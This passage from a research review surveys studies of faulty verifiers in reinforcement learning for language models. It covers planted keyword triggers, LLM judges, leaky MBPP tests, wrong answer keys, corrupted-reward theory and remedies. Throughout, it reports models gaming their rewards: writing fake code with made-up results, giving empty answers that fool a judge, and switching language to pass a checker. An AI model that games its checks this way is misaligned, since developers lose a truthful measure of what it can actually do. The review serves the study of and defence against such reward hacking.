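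### Planted errors in arithmetic training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. A program can compute the right answers, so they could add a chosen error to a perfect verifier and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested each trained model on 500 new problems. The table gives first-attempt accuracy after separate training runs.

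| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
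| Passes any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keyword errors had very different effects because learning to use a keyword could change the rest of the answer. With the programming word, the models learned to write what looked like code, followed by a made-up result. They could not run the code, so this replaced the working that would have given them the right answer. With the opening word, they still worked through most problems correctly, but accuracy stalled because the verifier also accepted wrong answers.

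The verifier that accepted near misses also stopped providing a useful training signal. By about the 50th update, it passed nearly every wrong answer, so in most groups all the answers received the same reward.

Reducing the number of verifier errors can make the outcome worse. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier passed only those above the right value or only those below it, accuracy fell further, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors push the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides roughly cancel out.

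False fails that depend on the answer's form did much less harm. In an extreme test, the verifier failed every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all the correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector didn't recognise as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect verifier. A model can get around such errors only if it can find a correct answer that passes. If the verifier fails every answer on some subject, the model can't learn that subject from the reward.

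These results come from simple sums and errors that the researchers chose. The results are fairly consistent within that setting, since the main patterns appeared in three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### How common the trigger is and how reliably it pays

To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues tested about 60 three-token phrases, each of which appeared in 5–15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. They trained one model per phrase, with a verifier that passed any answer containing it. They also calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers tend to be more accurate than the others in their group and negative if they tend to be less accurate. Four of the runs show the pattern:

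| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. Phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common, but faded during training if they were rare. In the last row, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

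The third row is surprising because an answer with the phrase always passes, so it earns at least as much as any other. Egashira and colleagues attribute the result to training towards correct answers, which doesn't reinforce a phrase that seldom appears in them. This indirect effect must have outweighed the direct reward for the phrase. The tipping point probably depends on the model and the task, so a developer shouldn't treat 6% as a safe level.

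The same verifier can therefore ruin training for one model but not for another. When Egashira and colleagues used the programming word with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never produced the word and learned almost as if the verifier were perfect.

A trigger also does less damage if it sometimes fails. When the programming word made the verifier accept wrong answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned nearly as well as with a perfect verifier.

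Correct answers always passed in these tests, so an unreliable trigger earned less reward on average than a correct answer. The model could still adopt the trigger early in training, when correct answers were rare and the trigger was easier to learn. If the verifier also failed many correct answers, a less reliable trigger could still earn more than a correct answer. Egashira and colleagues didn't vary trigger reliability and the rate of failed correct answers together, but they combined the opening word with the verifier that failed correct answers in English. OLMo then collapsed completely, although the opening word alone had caused only a plateau. Qwen avoided the collapse because it switched to Chinese and stopped using the word.

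### Language-model judges and verifier drift

Models can find such errors even if nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and five of ten training runs collapsed. The models in those runs mostly settled on answers with no content, within about 170 updates. The other five runs did not collapse, which suggests that chance affects whether a model finds the error. In another study they cite, 94% of a trained model's outputs became the same stock phrase.

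A verifier's error rates can also change because the model's mistakes become more convincing. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a verifier without an answer key passed 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from strong ones. These were different models, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the rate would change as one model trains.

More direct evidence comes from training on medical questions, where a judge decided which items on a checklist each answer satisfied. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because a test on a fixed set of answers would miss a change in either rate.

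### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

A verifier can make the same mistake every time without causing a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. Each task has about three original tests, which let some wrong programs through, and another project has added about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the verifier. Zhang did five training runs of 400 updates with each verifier and preregistered the main analysis.

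The training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, mostly because they passed more wrong programs from the start. The share of passes that the extra tests would have rejected rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 tasks that weren't in the training set. The models trained with the original tests scored 0.20 points lower, and the upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points. Zhang had decided beforehand that a bound below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful loss.

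That limit was generous because training raised scores on these tasks by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement. The study therefore rules out a collapse like those in the arithmetic experiments, but it can't show that leaky tests are harmless to a model that has more to learn.

The outcomes most likely differed because the false passes in MBPP had no common trigger, whereas in the arithmetic experiments one word triggered a false pass on every problem. A wrong MBPP program passes because of a gap in the tests for that task, and the same mistake is unlikely to help on other tasks. The program must also satisfy the original tests, so the model still has to do much of the intended work.

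Zhang's other findings fit this explanation. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single trick. Untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concluded that the tests were rewarding errors the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests.

The raw count also overstated the problem. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones and found that only about 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

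Zhang also trained two other small models for longer, 800 updates each, and false passes didn't become a larger share of the rewards in either. The test was sensitive enough to make this result convincing for one model, but for the other it would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run. A larger model might find a weakness that many tasks share, and we can't estimate how likely that is from these experiments.

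### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

A verifier also makes errors if its answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a set of mathematics problems whose keys were supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They removed 16.4% of the keys because these appeared to be correct. Earlier work had used this set to argue that training tolerates wrong keys, and Zhu and Kang argue that the correct keys had inflated that work's results.

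They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. After training with only wrong keys, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting the answer in the required format.

The model easily matches wrong keys of this kind because they are answers it already tends to give. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones. Its answers also became less varied, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

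They also tested five alternatives to standard GRPO with half the keys wrong. They gave one of these, Cai and colleagues' forward correction, the true error rates. None of the five consistently beat standard GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than GRPO with correct keys.

The forward correction failed because it rewards the wrong answer when the key is wrong. With a false fail rate of one half, it gives a pass a weight of 0.5 and a fail a weight of −0.5. On a problem with a wrong key, the correct answer always fails and gets −0.5, while the key's wrong answer passes and gets 0.5. The update therefore points the wrong way on half the problems. Any correction that treats all passes alike and all fails alike has the same flaw, because it can't reverse the rewards on those problems without also reversing them on the rest. The developer needs to know which keys are wrong, and she can't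 learn that from the average error rate.

The loss at intermediate error rates was smaller than the paper's title suggests. With half the keys wrong, the model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500. That is close to the loss in Lv's experiment, where 40% of questions had reversed rewards. The two studies used different models and kinds of error, but in both, a mixture of right and wrong rewards still produced most of the improvement on this benchmark.

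Zhu and Kang found larger losses from human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The forward correction didn't reliably recover the difference.

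### The theory of corrupted rewards

The general problem is older than these training methods. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses a boat-racing program that learned to circle a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets. It collected a high reward but lost every race. Ordinary noise would average out over many laps, but this error added to the program's reward on every lap.

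In their model, an agent moves between states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The only reward the agent sees is C(s, R(s)), where C describes how the reward channel distorts the true reward in that state. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best agent that knew the true rewards would.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if any true rewards and any distortions are possible, no agent can do well in every case. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s), and the distortion is changed so that the agent sees the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects a true reward of 80 over 100 steps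 in one, it collects 20 in the other.

A developer therefore has to make assumptions about the errors. Everitt and colleagues consider a case where some states are known to be safe and the channel distorts at most a fixed number of the others. Even then, an agent that tries to allow for the distortion can do almost as badly as possible. They suggest giving the agent other sources of information about the true reward. They also suggest having it choose at random among options with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. This random choice helps if good states greatly outnumber distorted ones.

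According to Gupta and Joshi, later researchers defined when one reward can replace another without being exploited, and showed that models eventually over-optimise learned rewards. No equation like Rad and colleagues' exists yet for exploitable errors in GRPO. Such an equation would have to include how likely the model is to sample a trigger, which Everitt and colleagues' worst-case results leave out.

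### Better verifiers and structural checks

Replacing the verifier, the most obvious remedy, often improves the trained model only slightly, even when the new verifier is more accurate on a fixed set of answers. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In one study, using TinyV to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had failed added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each update take 6% longer. These gains come mainly from correcting false fails, and TinyV may introduce new false passes that a model can exploit.

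Another approach is to train the judge on the tricks that have fooled it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search found other tricks that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. As the model changes, a developer would have to repeat the search or train an auditor alongside the model, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

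Structural checks can close a known loophole more completely. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models were supposed to infer a general rule but instead learned to list the expected labels. A verifier that also tested their answers on equivalent versions of the problem kept the gap between reward and true performance near zero. Such a check must be designed for the task, and it leaves other loopholes open.

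The evidence for all these defences is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false passes during training, and each covered a single task or a few models.

### Repairing the tests and the answer keys

Verifier errors are easier to repair if a developer can predict which tasks will have them. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, only 4,000 for all 250 training tasks, and ran both sets of tests on them. Tasks where more of these programs passed only the original tests tended to have more false passes later, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

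The false passes were also concentrated in a few tasks. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false passes, though Zhang calculated this from the training records and didn't retrain a model with only those tests repaired. Replacing all the original tests removed the inflated reward but raised ability by only 0.20 points, so in this case the main benefit was a more trustworthy measure of progress.

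Repairs can introduce errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 62% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected a known correct solution. In the same audit, a process that checked each repair by running it fixed 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks for $3.60 in total. Correcting wrong answer keys was the only remedy for them that worked for Zhu and Kang, whose team had two people agree on every corrected database query.

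### Scoring some answers with a trusted verifier

If a perfect verifier is too expensive to use for every update, a developer can use it for some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their arithmetic problems. Using the perfect verifier for one update in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but the programming word still caused a collapse. Using it for every second update prevented the collapse. At 256 answers per update, the two schedules would require 12,800 and 64,000 scores from the perfect verifier over a full run of 500 updates.

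In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct working. The flawed verifier then passed every answer, so its groups were unanimous and the models learned only from the trusted updates. This explains why training was slow but still moved in the right direction. Because the models still used the trigger, a developer who returned to the flawed verifier alone could lose the protection that the trusted updates gave.

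The results are similar to those for triggers that sometimes fail. With one trusted update in ten, a wrong answer with the trigger passes 90% of the time on average, and with one in two it passes 50% of the time. A 50% pass rate prevented a collapse in both experiments, but rates of 80% and 90% did not prevent serious damage. The amount of trusted scoring a developer needs may therefore depend on how attractive the trigger is while correct answers are still rare. Training the model on correct examples first might reduce that amount. The developer could test this by repeating the experiment from a more accurate starting model.
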